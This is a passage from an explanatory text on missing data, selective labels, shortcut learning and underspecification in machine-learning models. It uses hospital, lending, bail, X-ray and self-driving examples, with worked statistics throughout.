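Hospital records have the same weakness, and their gaps often result from the patient's own condition or treatment. Statisticians sort such gaps by cause. For example, an intensive-care unit may be supposed to check each patient's blood sugar overnight. If a meter breaks down now and then, the lost readings are "missing completely at random", and the remaining readings are a fair sample. If nurses skip some patients who don't speak their language, but the skipping is unrelated to blood sugar within each language group, the readings are "missing at random", a confusing name for a gap that a developer can repair by weighting on language. If nurses tend to check the patients who look shaky, the readings are "missing not at random", because the chance that a patient is checked depends on their blood sugar.

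Gaps of this last kind can be large. Suppose blood sugar falls dangerously low on 100 out of 1,000 patient-nights, and nurses take a reading on 95 of those nights and on 540 of the other 900. The records show a dangerous low on 95 of 635 measured nights, or 15%, when the true figure is 10%. Here ρ is about 0.22, more than twenty times the value in the blood-pressure example. Filling in the empty cells with the average of the recorded ones, a common fix, would extend the error to the unmeasured nights.

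*Moving beyond the empty cell* (El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) argues that healthcare data are essentially never missing at random. It cites an analysis of almost 25,000 intensive-care patients in the United States, in which English speakers had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients. One likely reason is that waking a patient who speaks no English means finding an interpreter at night. After adjustment for how ill patients were, staff also measured blood sugar 6% more often in Black patients and 11% more often in Hispanic patients than in White patients. These differences are small, and the true gaps could be smaller still, since the confidence intervals all start at about 1%. But they are a problem for a model that treats frequent checks as a sign of severe illness, because a check may instead reflect a worried doctor or a patient who could ask for one.

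"Essentially never" is probably too strong, because meters do break. A developer looking at an empty cell usually can't tell whether a meter broke or a nurse decided not to take the reading, and has to ask someone who works on the ward.

El Mir and colleagues also describe patients who have no row in the table at all. A developer who checks the table for empty cells could find none, even though these patients are missing. Black Americans whose hearts stop outside hospital are less likely to be resuscitated and taken to hospital, so a file of hospital patients leaves many of them out. In Australia, Indigenous patients are almost four times as likely as others to leave intensive care against medical advice, at which point their records stop. Patients who left this way had almost 50% higher mortality over the next eight years than those who stayed.

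### Counting what has appeared only once

Weighting can help correct a skewed dataset because it contains some of the people it under-represents, but it can't help with a situation that has no records. However, the number of situations that have occurred exactly once can be used to estimate how often new ones will occur. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

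A hospital can estimate how often it will see a new type of patient by counting the types that appear only once in its records. If it has sorted 10,000 records into types and 120 types appear once, then only those 120 records, or 1.2%, would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. As long as the next patient is a random draw from the same source, that patient is in the same position as each record was when compared with the rest. The chance that the next patient is of a new type is therefore also about 1.2%. At 500 decisions a day, the hospital should expect about six patients a day of a type it has never recorded.

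The algebra confirms this. Let pᵢ be the chance that a case is of type i. In n cases, the expected number of types that appear exactly once is the sum over all types of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because the single appearance can fall in any of n places and the other n − 1 cases must all be of other types. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that a case is of type i and that n − 1 other cases all missed that type. Added up, the terms give the chance that a case is new to someone who has seen n − 1 others. (The difference between n − 1 and n is negligible for a large file.)

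The method can be used without knowing how many types exist. It doesn't identify the unseen types or show how badly the model will handle them. A model may give a sensible score to a patient of a new type, so six such patients a day don't necessarily mean six mistakes. A type with two or three records counts as seen, even though the model has had little chance to learn it.

Collecting more records lowers the figure, often slowly. If the hospital doubles its file to 20,000 and finds that 200 types now appear once, the estimate drops only from 1.2% to 1%. Some of the old one-off types have appeared again, but new ones have replaced them. (Researchers have applied the same count to false statements by chatbots.)

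### What counts as a new type

The 1.2% depends on how the hospital sorts its records. Invented but plausible counts for the same 10,000 patients show that the percentage varies widely with the definition used.

| Patients are of the same type if they share | Types seen once | Estimated chance that the next patient is new | New patients in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint | 5 | 0.05% | 1 every four days |
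| Main complaint, age band and way of arriving | 120 | 1.2% | 6 a day |
| All of that, plus pulse, blood pressure and temperature in bands | 3,800 | 38% | 190 a day |
| Every recorded fact to the last digit | 10,000 | 100% | 500 a day |

None of these is the true figure. The last definition makes every patient new, which is correct but not useful. The first treats a baby with a fever and a pensioner with a fever as the same type, which no doctor would accept. A sensible definition would group two patients together when the same decision is right for both, for the same reasons. Writing one requires knowing which differences matter, and people who think data can be complete enough disagree about that with people who doubt it. A developer who quotes a Good–Turing estimate should therefore publish the definition of a type with it. The definition can use only what the form records, so two patients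 who differ only in skin colour will count as one type if the form has no field for it.

The other condition is random sampling, which skewed records don't meet. The estimate is the chance that the next record will be of a type not yet in the file, provided records keep entering the file as before. The imaginary hospital sends children elsewhere, so they add nothing to its count of 120. On a night when the children's clinic is closed, the share of patients of a new type will be well above 1.2%, and no calculation on the old file could have shown this. When certain patients tend to stay out of a file, their types are likely to be missing too, so the estimate will usually be too low.

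Clusters of related cases can make a rare type count as well known. Suppose fifteen guests from one wedding arrive with the same rare food poisoning. The type appears fifteen times in the file, although the hospital has seen it on only one evening. If rare types tend to arrive in batches, few of them will appear exactly once, and the file will seem more complete than it is. The hospital could count each outbreak as a single case if somebody noticed that the patients were connected.

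### Three over n

A cruder method requires a definition of failure but not of types. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it runs n times without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The imaginary hospital's requirement of 300 critically ill patients without a miss came from the same calculation.

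The rule also applies to situations. If a type of patient is absent from 10,000 randomly drawn records, it probably makes up fewer than 3 in 10,000 patients, or about one a week at 500 patients a day. There could still be six patients a day whose types are missing from the records, because a great many types can each be that rare.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence, through driving alone, that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death (RAND, *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 2016). That distance is 3 divided by the death rate, so human drivers would have three deaths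 over it on average. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has since covered the distance that looked out of reach in 2016. Its cars had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October 2026 (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). Tesla's robotaxis had reached 10 million by early December (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

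The mileage doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the bound holds only for miles without a death, and 300 million is barely above the minimum. Injuries are much more common, so they give much better evidence. In its own analysis of 270 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies roughly 185 such crashes instead of the expected total of about 1,025, a difference too large to be due to chance. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse.

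But the rule of three, like Good–Turing estimation, applies only when new cases arise under the same conditions as the data. Waymo's analysis covers driving in the Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco metropolitan areas. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers driving on country roads, in snow and over mountain passes. Three hundred million miles in warm cities are strong evidence about driving in warm cities, but a company that wants to operate in Minneapolis in January has to start its count again or argue that snow makes no difference. Software updates raise the same problem, because miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only if the update made nothing worse.

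### Counting combinations

A dataset can contain an enormous number of miles or records and still leave out particular circumstances. Combinatorial coverage, a measure from software testing, shows which ones are missing. A developer lists the conditions that might matter and the values each can take, then counts how many combinations of values appear in the data. Here are six imaginary test drives with four conditions.

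| Drive | Night | Rain | Roadworks | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no |

The six drives cover each condition on its own, because every column contains both a yes and a no, but they don't cover every pair of conditions. Four conditions make six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of yes and no, which makes 24. The drives contain 19 of these (79%). The five missing combinations are a cyclist at night, a cyclist in the rain, roadworks at night, roadworks in the rain, and a cyclist at roadworks. For three conditions at a time, the drives cover 18 of 32 combinations (56%), and for all four together, 6 of 16 (38%).

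The number of combinations grows very quickly as a developer adds conditions. Twenty conditions with three values each, such as dry, wet and icy for the road surface, produce about 3.5 billion combinations.

| Conditions taken together | Possible combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 30,780 |
| 4 | 392,445 |
| All 20 | about 3.5 billion |

A tester who can choose the cases can cover the smaller numbers of combinations fairly easily, because each drive includes many combinations at once. With twenty conditions, one drive covers 190 of the 1,710 pairs. Recorded data cover combinations much less efficiently, since most records repeat the same common circumstances. Suppose three conditions each occur in 1% of drives, independently of one another. In 100,000 recorded drives, any given pair will occur together about ten times. All three will occur together in one drive per million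 on average, so the recorded data most likely contain no example. By the rule of three, the developer would have to record 3 million drives to be 95% sure of recording at least one.

Whether a missing combination of conditions matters depends on how the conditions interact. If rain and roadworks each make driving a little harder and their effects add up, a model that has learned about them separately may cope with both at once. But if rain makes the temporary lane markings invisible, records of dry roadworks and ordinary wet roads won't prepare a model for the combination. In ordinary software, one or two conditions are often enough to trigger a fault, so testers who cover every pair catch a good share of faults. Developers of learned models have less reason to assume that covering pairs is enough, because nobody wrote the model's rule or can read off which conditions it combines.

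The coverage score can also be misleading. A combination counts as covered after one appearance, which is rarely enough to learn from. Some missing combinations are impossible, such as an icy road at 35°C, and the developer has to remove them by hand or the score will be too low. The score also includes only the conditions listed in the table, so the six drives could cover all 16 combinations without including a fallen tree, because the table has no column for one.

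Unlike Good–Turing estimation, combinatorial coverage lists specific gaps and doesn't depend on random sampling. The taxi company might learn from a Good–Turing estimate that 1% of its journeys will be of a new kind, but not what those new kinds are. With the coverage table, it can see which five pairs are missing and send a car out on a wet night to look for roadworks. The developer can also use the table to look for subgroups on which a model fails, by calculating the error rate separately for each combination that has enough records.

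## Outcomes that were never recorded

A bank could have records covering every combination of age, income and job, and still not know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where outcomes are known only for cases in which an earlier decision allowed someone to observe them. A hospital can link its files to the death register to find out whether a patient died after a doctor sent her home, but a bank can't look up the result of a loan that was never made.

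A decision model has to compare the outcomes of different choices. To choose between two drugs, for example, a doctor needs to know how the patient would do on each, but the patient takes only one. Statisticians call what would have happened under the other choice the counterfactual outcome.

### What 600 loans reveal about 1,000 applicants

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 600 of them, and 60 of those borrowers default. The bank's files don't show how many of the 1,000 would have defaulted if it had lent to everyone. They are consistent with any number from 60 (6%), if all 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, to 460 (46%), if all 400 would have defaulted.

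In symbols, with r for the default rate that the rejected applicants would have had:

default rate among all applicants = 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × r

Since r can be anything from 0 to 100%, the range is as wide as the share of applicants the bank rejected, which is 40 points. With 10,000 applications and the same approval rate, the bank would know the 10% more precisely, but the range would still run from about 6% to 46%. Economists call this an identification problem, a problem that doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

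The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a general method for handling such problems. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes the method and applies it to AI. The analyst starts with the range of possible values that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions and reports how much each one narrows that range.

| Assumption about the rejected applicants | Default rate among all applicants | What would make it false |
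|---|---|---|
| None | 6% to 46% | Nothing |
| They would default at least as often as approved applicants | 10% to 46% | Loan officers turned away good payers, through prejudice or poor judgement |
| Also, their default rate would be at most 30 points higher | 10% to 22% | The officers were very good at spotting people who would not repay |
| Also, those who borrowed elsewhere would have done the same at this bank | 12% to 18% | The other lender made smaller loans or chased late payments harder |
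| Instead, applicants with the same job status default equally often, approved or not | 12.5% | The officers also relied on something the form leaves out |

The fourth row needs new data as well as an assumption. Suppose 200 of the rejected applicants borrowed from another lender and 40 of them defaulted. If the limits of 10% and 40% apply to the other 200, that group would add between 20 and 80 defaults. Adding the 40 defaults at the other lender and the bank's own 60 gives a total of 120 to 180.

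The estimate in the last row leaves out the other lender's data and assumes that outcomes are missing at random once the bank takes job status into account. Suppose 500 applicants had steady jobs and 500 did not. The bank approved 400 of those with steady jobs, and 5% of them defaulted. It approved 200 of those without, and 20% of them defaulted. Applying those rates to the rejected applicants gives 5 more defaults among the 100 with steady jobs and 60 more among the 300 without. Together with the 60 defaults among approved applicants, the total is 125.

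Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less believable as their assumptions get stronger. The 12.5% depends on the most doubtful assumption, even though it looks like the most useful answer in the table. The statistician Donald Rubin argued in 1977 that this assumption becomes safer as a file records more background facts. Manski replies that there is no general reason to expect this, and that an extra fact can even make the assumption less safe. If the bank's officers rejected applicants because of how they came across in an interview, recording more detail about the applicants' jobs would do little to make the assumption safer.

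Dominitz and Manski analyse election polling from May 2024 in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but the response rate was below 1.4%. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Almost all the information in the usual estimate therefore came from the assumption that people who didn't respond were like those who did.

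A bank can still make a decision when it knows only a range for the default rate. Suppose a loan earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $5,000 if not, and between 10% and 40% of rejected applicants would default. Lending to all of them would earn $400 per applicant at the low end and lose $1,400 at the high end. A bank that plans for the worst case would lend to none of them. Another rule, minimax regret, minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best choice. Lending to nobody could cost the bank $400 per applicant in missed profit, and lending to everyone could cost $1,400. Lending to a random 22% of them would limit the shortfall to about $311 per applicant, and the bank would also start to learn the actual default rate.

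### Whether AI can supply the assumptions

Dominitz and Manski claim that AI systems built on current machine learning will be no better than people at developing credible assumptions about missing data. Part of their argument is mathematical and applies to any reasoner, however capable. Narrowing the range of 6% to 46% from the bank's files alone requires an assumption, because both extremes fit the files equally well.

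The rest of the claim is about what today's systems can do, and there is little evidence for it. Dominitz and Manski found that published machine-learning methods generally delete incomplete records, reweight the rest or fill the gaps with artificial values, usually assuming that data are missing at random. They found no method that reports a range. They also say that many practitioners believe very detailed data make this assumption safe.

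This is good evidence about the habits of researchers and the software they use to fill in tables, but much weaker evidence about a language model asked to investigate the bank's problem. The model could read the officers' notes to find out why they rejected people, suggest getting records from other lenders, or propose limits on r and list what would make them wrong. All of this takes knowledge of how lending works, which is plentiful in text. Dominitz and Manski don't report giving any AI system a problem of this kind, so their pessimism about current systems is a conjecture. They do say they can't rule out unpublished methods, or a future kind of AI that handles uncertainty in a way nobody has thought of.

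Researchers could test the claim on problems whose missing outcomes later become known, as when the vaccination count revealed the errors in the Facebook survey. Economists and AI systems would each give a range and defend it, and the researchers would check how often the ranges contained the true value and how wide they were. The problems would have to be new, since a language model may have been trained on the answers to old ones.

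### Asthma and overlap

The same arithmetic applies to medical treatments. Suppose half the patients in a file took drug A and 80% of them survived, while the other half took drug B and 60% survived. If everyone had taken A, between 40% and 90% would have survived, and if everyone had taken B, between 30% and 80%. The advantage of A is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points. For any yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so doctors can never tell from records alone which treatment is better. They also have to know something about why patients got one drug and not the other.

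*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Koch and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

The pattern in the data was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk, so they treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. Asthmatics also tended to seek help sooner. The care worked so well that fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the treatment that kept them alive. A held-out test would not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in the test records had received the same care and the rule would have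 improved the model's score.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but nobody could see how they reached their predictions. The researchers judged them too risky for real patients and chose a simpler model. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) explained that the networks had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and that even if the team removed it, they would not know what other bad patterns remained. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) presents a pneumonia model in which chest pain and heart disease also appear to lower the risk. Caruana considers that model good for a health insurer, which only needs to know how patients fare under the care they normally get, but it needs repair before it can guide treatment.

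Statisticians can compare two treatments for a type of patient only if some patients of that type received each one. They call this condition overlap, and the pneumonia file lacked it. If doctors sent no asthmatics home, the share who would have survived there could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and neither weighting the records nor adding more from the same doctors would narrow that range.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail here, even when the data include every fact the experts used. They propose using the experts' consistency to infer some of the missing outcomes. If doctors nearly always admit a certain type of patient, a developer can treat that agreement as evidence that such patients need admission. This would have protected the asthmatics,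 but it would also preserve any mistake that all the doctors share.

### Judges who disagree

When decision-makers disagree, similar cases can get different decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses this overlap to study bail in New York City, where judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The court finds out whether a released defendant comes back for the hearing, but not whether a jailed one would have.

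Some judges are more lenient than others, and which judge a defendant gets is largely a matter of chance. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss one. A researcher can use a model to pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The outcomes of all 90 are on file, so the researcher doesn't have to guess how many of the ten missed a court date. If seven did, 11 of the remaining 80 missed one, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80. Adding the model's ten to the ten the lenient judge jailed would therefore match the strict judge's total of 20, with three fewer missed court dates.

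Kleinberg and colleagues found that their model chose better than the stricter judges. In a simulation of a full policy, it could reduce crime, including failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges. The simulated policy releases some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved, using released defendants with similar records. If the judges had noticed something worrying that the records left out, the estimates would be too favourable.

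The bank could use the same approach if it assigned applications to its loan officers at random. Suppose the most lenient officer approves 90% of applicants, and 13% of those borrowers default. Because the officer's applicants are a random sample, the default rate among all applicants must be between 11.7% and 21.7%, give or take sampling error. That range is about as narrow as the one in the third row of the table, and it requires no assumption about the rejected applicants. But if the assignment isn't random, for example because the lenient officer handles the branch in the richest part of town, the range applies only to that branch's customers.

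### When the file records something else

When the outcome they care about was never recorded, developers often predict a recorded one instead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used American model that selected patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The health systems wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but insurance claims record costs, not needs, so the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

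The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a hospital where patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If the hospital had replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, Black patients' share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

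The model did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year on average than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor because of work or transport, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by it. Care that patients never receive generates no bill, so the model scored untreated illness as if it were good health.

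To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same inputs with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

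Even with the better label, the data lack an outcome the hospital needs. A hospital with limited places wants to choose the patients the programme would help most, so it has to compare each patient's health with and without the programme, but only one of these outcomes is ever recorded. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most. That may often be true, but some patients may be too sick for an extra nurse to help, and a model that predicts illness can't identify them.

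### Models that change their own data

Once a model is in use, its recommendations affect which outcomes enter the next file. The old file had 200 loans to people without a steady job. If the bank's model rejects all such applicants, the next file will have no loans to them, and a new model trained on it can't learn that many of them would have repaid.

In medicine, a model can also make its own predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating the patients with the worst predicted survival, whose tumours grow fastest. But fast-growing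 tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these numbers surviving for six months.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

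Although twenty more patients die, the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more, which makes survivors easier to tell apart from those who die. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

A model's measured performance can fall because the model is helping patients. Suppose a clinic that used to give nobody a heart drug starts giving it to patients whom a model rates as high-risk. If the drug works, fewer of them have heart attacks, and their heart attack rate moves closer to that of the low-risk patients. This lowers the model's AUROC, a measure of how well its ratings separate patients who have heart attacks from those who don't. A manager who sees only the AUROC might withdraw the model even though it is saving lives.

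Calibration, another common check, has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match what happens, so half the patients given a 50% chance of survival survive. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survive after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, it hasn't changed outcomes. Either the treatments stayed the same, or they changed only for patients on whom treatment has no effect. A useful model should therefore lose its calibration, as will a harmful one, so the hospital has to check whether more patients survive.

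These results come from a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that had previously treated everybody or nobody. Real treatment policies are more complicated, so a manager can't tell from a change in the AUROC alone whether a model is helping or harming patients. Still, the examples show that a good score after deployment doesn't prove a model is safe.

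A prediction can stop doctors from learning even when it changes nobody's outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which the patient would have died anyway. If doctors stop treatment because a model predicts no chance of survival, the death appears to confirm the model, and nobody finds out what treatment would have done. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could go on for years with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to blood outside the body. If patients who have had stem-cell transplants are denied ECMO because of a model, the machines could improve enough to save them, and nobody would find out.

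*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction. Both methods require the hospital to record whether the doctor saw the prediction. The patients treated despite a poor prediction may also have looked stronger than their records showed, in which case their survival is weak evidence of how other patients with poor predictions would fare if treated.

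### Getting the missing outcomes

The most direct solution is to collect some of the missing outcomes by making the opposite decision in randomly chosen cases. If the bank lends to 400 randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally reject, and 20% of them default, it knows that r is probably between 16% and 24%. The default rate among all applicants is then between about 12.4% and 15.6%, a range of about 3 points instead of 40. If the bank earns $1,000 on each good loan and loses $5,000 on each bad one, the experiment costs it $80,000, which a large lender might consider cheap. The experiment also leaves the 80 people who default with damaged credit records and debts they can't clear.

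To find out whether a model improves decisions, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which groups of doctors are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not. The researchers then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Comparing a hospital's results before and after it introduces the model is easier, but a new drug or a mild winter could cause the difference. If a hospital already plans to introduce a model in stages, it can randomise the order of the wards and get much of the benefit of a trial at little extra cost.

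Trials have missing outcomes too. If 10% of the patients in one group drop out, researchers can only narrow that group's survival rate to a range 10 points wide, unless they assume something about the dropouts. That is still much narrower than the 50-point range in the example of the two drugs.

Sometimes an experiment that nobody would agree to run happens by chance. No court would release defendants at random to see who comes back, but it can randomly assign them to judges, some of whom release more defendants than others. Similarly, an intensive-care unit that fills up on some nights turns away patients it would have admitted on others. The two groups of patients are comparable if those nights are otherwise ordinary, but probably not if the unit filled up because of a flu outbreak.

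Chance variation provides outcomes only for cases where the decision could have gone either way. Even when the hospital is full, doctors would find a bed for an asthmatic with severe pneumonia. Caruana points out that collecting the correct data on asthma would be unethical, because it would mean withholding care from people doctors expect to die without it. For these patients, a developer has to rely on what doctors know about how the two diseases and their treatments work, or leave the decision to the doctors.

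## What a model learns from incomplete data and what it would need to learn

A held-out test would not have revealed the pneumonia program's mistake about asthmatics, and every held-out test has the same weakness. When a developer splits one dataset at random, both parts lack the same situations and facts and contain the same accidental patterns. A model that relies on one of those patterns scores well on both parts, even if the pattern exists nowhere else.

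### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model picks up a pattern that goes with the right answer in the recorded cases but not where people want to use it. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a clear example in chest X-rays. They trained a neural network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from a patient-care network in Indiana.

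The 0.931 was misleading even about the two hospitals that supplied the data. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. The combined score could exceed both because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. AUROC is calculated over pairs of one ill and one well patient, and in about 73% of the pairs in the combined data, the ill patient is from Mount Sinai and the well one is from the NIH. A model that can tell the hospitals apart ranks all of these pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. If it guesses at random on the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, its AUROC is still about 0.86. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, the AUROC was 0.861.

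A second network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. It used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but covering the tokens would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

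To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was causing the problem, they built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how many of the cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUROC on held-out images | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
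| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

A developer who chose whichever of these networks had the best held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column could be off by about 0.09, but the gap between the two columns in the bottom row is much larger.

Building a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one set of images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

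External validation can miss a shortcut too, if the shortcut works everywhere. Many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat the collapse. A model that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss the patients who have no tube yet and need a diagnosis.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the X-ray experiment, the shortcut raised the held-out score, so a good fitting procedure was bound to find it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem, underspecification, which arises even when a shortcut brings no advantage. Several rules may fit the data equally well, and the fitting procedure returns one of them more or less by accident.

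One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Growth of about 10% a day fits a disease with β = 0.6 and D = 2 (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1) as well as one with β = 0.15 and D = 20 (0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1). In the standard epidemic equations, the first disease infects about 1.5% of the population at its peak, and the second about 30%. More case counts from the same early weeks would not distinguish the two, so epidemiologists use knowledge from outside the case counts, such as how long patients carry the virus.

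Learned models have millions of numbers to set instead of two. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. They averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs held out of training, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about 11 points apart on the pixelated photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict which copies would do best or worst on the pixelated ones.

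The researchers found the same thing in a medical model meant for real use. They trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from four types of camera. The copies' scores varied more on images from a fifth type than on the ordinary held-out test. Two copies that were about equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar cameras differed markedly on the new one. A hospital that bought one of these copies could not have known from the held-out results whether it had the one that did better on the new camera.

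Both sets of experiments are now dated. The X-ray network had only about 7 million adjustable numbers, and by 2020 a larger image model already did much better than ResNet-50, averaging 55.5% on the pixelated photographs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Scale raised the accuracy and narrowed the spread, but the spread was still roughly eight times as large as on ordinary photographs.

Later work reports the same kinds of failure. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network for recognising COVID-19 on chest X-rays whose AUROC dropped from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, drawn from a longer period of the pandemic. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) covers models that predict the behaviour of several interacting agents.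 When the inputs were raw, correlated sensor readings and the training data included few deliberate interventions, the researchers judged it practically intractable to learn relations that would hold in other settings. Correlated inputs are a typical cause of underspecification, because a model can use either of two readings that always change together.

The percentages from 2018 and 2020 are a poor guide to the models of 2026, but the problem remains. If two rules give the same answer on every case in a dataset, testing on that dataset can't distinguish them.

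### A limit on the error in a new place

Theorists have tried to work out how much a model's error can grow when it moves. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for models that make yes-or-no predictions. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the model has learned. The left side, ε_T(h), is the rule's error rate in the target, the place where the model is used. The term ε_S(h) is its error rate in the source, the population that supplied the training cases. An ordinary held-out test estimates ε_S(h).

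The distance d measures how different the two populations are for models of this type. Any two rules that such a model could learn have a disagreement rate in each population, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of rules. A difference between the populations that no such rule could detect adds nothing to d.

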